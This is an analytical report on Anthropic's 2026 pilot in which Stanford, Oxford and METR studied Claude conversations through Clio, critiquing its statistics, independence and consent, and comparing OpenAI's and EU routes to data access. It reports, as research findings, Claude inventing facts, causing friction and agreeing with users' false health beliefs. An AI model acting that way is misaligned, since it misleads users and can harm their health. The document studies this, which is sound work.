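In February 2026, Anthropic began working with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced AI models can do. Each group proposed a study and wrote the questions, called facets, that Clio would answer about every conversation. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped adapt the questions for Clio. The team also assessed the legal risks but says it did not steer anyone away from unflattering findings.

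Clio then did a trial run on WildChat so the researchers could compare its answers with the conversations. They could revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final version.

For the real runs, Anthropic's staff drew about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 from the programming tool Claude Code for METR. All the conversations were from free or paid consumer plans in April and May 2026. Anthropic left out business customers and API users.

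Each study had its own random sample, so two studies rarely covered the same conversations. This largely prevented differencing between studies, but it also meant that nobody could follow the same users over time, for example to see whether a false belief fades. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its threat model before allowing that.

Staff read every open-ended cluster before passing it on, and altered or removed some:

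| Study | Share of clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out the badly worded facet that Anthropic withdrew completely. Anthropic told the researchers why it had changed each cluster. It says it shared most of the clusters about misuse and held back only those that described how users got around its safeguards.

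Stanford's paper instead describes this step as removing conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies. If that were right, researchers could learn almost nothing about misuse from the study. Anthropic's account is more specific, and readers can compare it with the clusters Anthropic has published.

The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results. Anthropic then checked their drafts and asked for corrections to how they described Clio. In August, after the audit by Imperial College London, it published the exact outputs the researchers had received. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the published data has 2,077 rows. The same conversation counts in many rows because Clio puts it in a cluster for every facet that applies to it.

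### What Stanford found

The only full write-up so far is Stanford's *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It uses 17 facets to study what work people bring to Claude, who directs that work and where it goes wrong.

The researchers found that 56% of tasks were "consequential" or "high-stakes", meaning that a mistake would affect other people, be hard to undo or do serious damage. In its summary, Anthropic reported this as over half of all conversations. But 34% of conversations contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Similarly, the paper's finding that Claude actively teaches in 67% of conversations leaves out the 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. Including them lowers the share to 47%.

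The judge decided that the user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, and that Claude did most of the work in 18%. That second figure was 58.7% when someone wanted a slide deck and 4.9% when someone wanted medical guidance. The music teacher would probably count as leading, because she asked for the email and supplied the facts. But the label is a poor measure of influence, since the assistant's agreement could affect her treatment more than the email does.

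The results on friction are more informative about Claude's own behaviour. Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that slows the user's progress, and the judge found it in 49.7% of conversations. Claude alone caused it in 38.6% of these cases, and an unclear request that Claude then misread caused it in another 42.0%. Claude was therefore at least partly responsible for friction in about 40% of all conversations. Invented facts caused 8.3% of the cases of friction, which is about 4% of all conversations. This figure doesn't measure how often Claude invents facts, because a false claim that nobody notices causes no friction.

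Shao and colleagues also argue that productive friction, the kind that leads to clarification or learning, is concentrated in high-stakes work. As evidence, they report that the third of topics with frequent and mostly productive friction contain 40.8% of the consequential and high-stakes tasks. But topics differ in size, so if these topics also contained about 40% of all conversations, high-stakes tasks would be about as common in them as elsewhere.

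The researchers interpret another result in opposite ways within the same paper. Users reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential tasks but only 52% of high-stakes ones, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. In the results section, the researchers take this as a sign that people examine the output most closely when the stakes are highest, but in the conclusion they warn that human oversight may weaken in those same tasks. Reading a few dozen of these conversations might show which interpretation is right, but nobody at Stanford could read them.

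The comparison between countries is the weakest part. Across 19 countries, people sought understanding more often where the government was better prepared for AI (a correlation of 0.54, *p* = 0.018) and less often used answers directly (−0.46, *p* = 0.049). The team tested three such correlations, and neither of these is significant at the usual 5% level after a standard correction for multiple tests.

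### How the questions were tested

Stanford's preparation gives an idea of how much checking an outside team can do. For each facet, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model agreed with them 56% of the time, and they then rewrote the prompts until it agreed on all ten.

A perfect score on the ten conversations the team used to fix the prompts is weak evidence that the judge will be accurate on the next 250,000. Even with ten fresh conversations, a judge that is right only 74% of the time would get them all right one time in twenty. Such a small sample would also rarely show whether the judge can detect rare behaviour. If the assistant endorses a false belief about an illness in 0.2% of conversations, ten random ones have only a 2% chance of including at least one case.

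The team also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the judge used the available labels, with the normalised entropy

H / log *K*,

where *K* is the number of labels and H is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the answers. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Task criticality scored 0.75. This is useful for finding a question that always gets the same answer, but a judge that picked labels at random would score 1.

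Shao and colleagues asked about high-stakes tasks in two separate facets and got nearly the same rate, 7.9% and 7.8% of all conversations. Both facets used nearly the same definition, though, so this cross-check shows that the judge is consistent but doesn't show that its judgments are correct.

### Early results from Oxford and METR

In early December 2026, Anthropic's announcement still listed the other two write-ups as unfinished, so only short summaries are available. Oxford is studying how people feel while they use Claude. When Claude was warm, users tended to be positive, and when it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back. Eccentric behaviour from Claude was associated with intellectual engagement. The patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of web browsing.

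A correlation like this can't show who influenced whom. It may also come partly from the judge, because Claude infers both the user's mood and its own warmth from the same transcript. A conversation that seems pleasant overall could get high marks for both.

METR wants to know how much time coding agents save. Its measure, set out in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), is

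time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI.

In the pilot, Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that estimate with how long the task took with Claude. Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new model, and early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also tested Claude's estimates on tasks from an older study in which developers' actual times were known, and found that the estimates correlated with those times.

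If Claude doubled every estimate, the correlation would be just as strong, but every time saving would look twice as large. That error would affect two models equally, so a comparison between them would still be valid unless people's requests changed, for example if they gave the new model harder tasks whose length Claude is worse at guessing.

For the earlier study, METR had its own staff's transcripts, so it could read 100 messages labelled as typed by a person and confirm that no model had written them. It can't do even this simple check in the pilot.

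### How independent the studies were

The groups chose their questions, drew their own conclusions and could publish results that Anthropic disliked. The contracts let the company intervene on only four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. This gave the groups real independence, and Stanford's finding that half of conversations involve friction is unflattering to Anthropic.

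Anthropic controlled nearly everything else. It drew the samples, ran Clio, paid for the runs and had the final say on what data to share. It chose groups that had expertise it lacked, but also groups it already knew and trusted to tolerate the problems of a pilot. Groups that hope for another study also have some reason to soften any criticism of the first.

Nobody outside the company can confirm that a sample was random or that Clio ran as described. An enclave with attestation, like the one Google uses for phone recordings, could prove which program had run, but not that the provider had given it a fair sample.

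How much a review right restricts researchers depends on what they study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from a separate project on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected the evidence for them. Confidential information is also one of the four grounds in the pilot. That ground probably mattered little for questions about consumers' chats, but it could matter a great deal if a team studied, say, how often a safeguard fails.

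### Why the pilot was slow

Anthropic's own researchers refine a facet over several weeks by running it, looking at the clusters and rewriting it. Outside groups couldn't do this with Claude data, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review before they saw it, so they tested their questions on WildChat instead. But WildChat's users chat more casually and write more fiction than Claude's do. Some questions that worked well in testing produced misleading categories when run on Claude data, and the researchers couldn't revise them and try again.

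This, the legal review and the manual reading of clusters made the pilot slow by an AI company's standards and took a lot of staff time. Anthropic says it hasn't decided whether it can expand the programme, and is asking researchers what they would want to study.

An inexpensive improvement would be to let outside researchers first test their questions on Claude conversations that volunteers have agreed to let people read. The sample would be biased, but the test only has to reveal badly worded questions.

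### Working with OpenAI, or without any company

OpenAI has mostly worked with outsiders as co-authors, as in the ChatGPT usage study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. In June 2026 it opened a more formal route, the Economic Research Exchange, and by August it had named a first group of researchers.

OpenAI's (2026) call for proposals offers each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant. Researchers get access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, but never to conversations. Unlike in Anthropic's pilot, they or their assistants do the analysis, which should make mistakes easier to notice and fix.

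The publication terms are looser, which favours OpenAI. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but have to share interim findings and coordinate publication with the company to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Almost any objection could count as a matter of "appropriate context". These terms are preliminary, and the signed contracts may be more precise. OpenAI also favours proposals that fit its team's priorities, and the programme covers only economics, so a psychiatrist couldn't use it to study how often ChatGPT goes along with delusions.

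An outside researcher could try the AI Observatory, which Reuel leads with Shayne Longpre. It combines seven existing collections of conversations that users agreed to share, totalling 24,521 conversations between 5,000 people and 52 models. Researchers can use it to compare companies, which no provider's own data allows. But a behaviour that occurs in 0.2% of conversations would appear only about 49 times, spread across all those models and three years.

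### A legal right to data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act lets a national regulator, rather than the company, decide which researchers get access to a service's internal data. This applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which face the Act's strictest rules. Researchers who apply must be studying a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to public health or elections. They must also belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

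If the regulator approves, the company has to provide the data. The company can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to answer the question. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure environment much like a research data centre.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), so the route is not open yet. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation. The decision creates no such duty for Claude.

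It also covers only part of ChatGPT. The duties apply to its search function, which had about 159.1 million monthly users. A researcher's request might cover the music teacher's conversation if her assistant looked up fasting on the web, but it might not if the assistant simply agreed with her, which is the more worrying case. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

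### What users are told

People who answer a survey know that they are taking part in research, whereas the music teacher was writing to her doctor. In the November 2025 version of its help page on Clio, Anthropic tells users that it studies aggregate patterns and may share them with outside audiences or the public. That version predates the pilot and doesn't mention that outsiders might write the questions. It also doesn't give users a way to opt out.

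Whether a user's privacy settings keep her out of such research depends on the study. METR's sample included only people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the Claude.ai samples that Stanford and Oxford used, so those samples may have included people who had declined to let their chats be used for training. The ChatGPT usage study excluded people who had opted out of training. Google's Recorder analysis includes only people who turned a setting on.

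There is a case for offering users a choice about being studied, even when the published aggregate is meant to reveal nothing about any individual. The privacy protection could fail, and disclosure isn't the only thing a person could object to. A patient might not want her illness used in a study of gullible patients, for example. EU law gives her some support. Producing even an anonymous result involves processing personal data, and where a company relies on its own legitimate interests to do so, users have a right to object.

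A better argument is that opting out biases the results, but the effect may be small. Suppose 10% of users opt out, and seriously ill users are twice as likely to do so as the average user. If seriously ill users account for nearly all the endorsed false beliefs about illness, a sample of 250,000 conversations from the remaining users would contain about 444 cases instead of 500. That error is slightly smaller than the error that remains after people check 300 of the judge's flags. Asking people to opt in would reduce accuracy far more, because most people never change a default setting and those who do are unusual.
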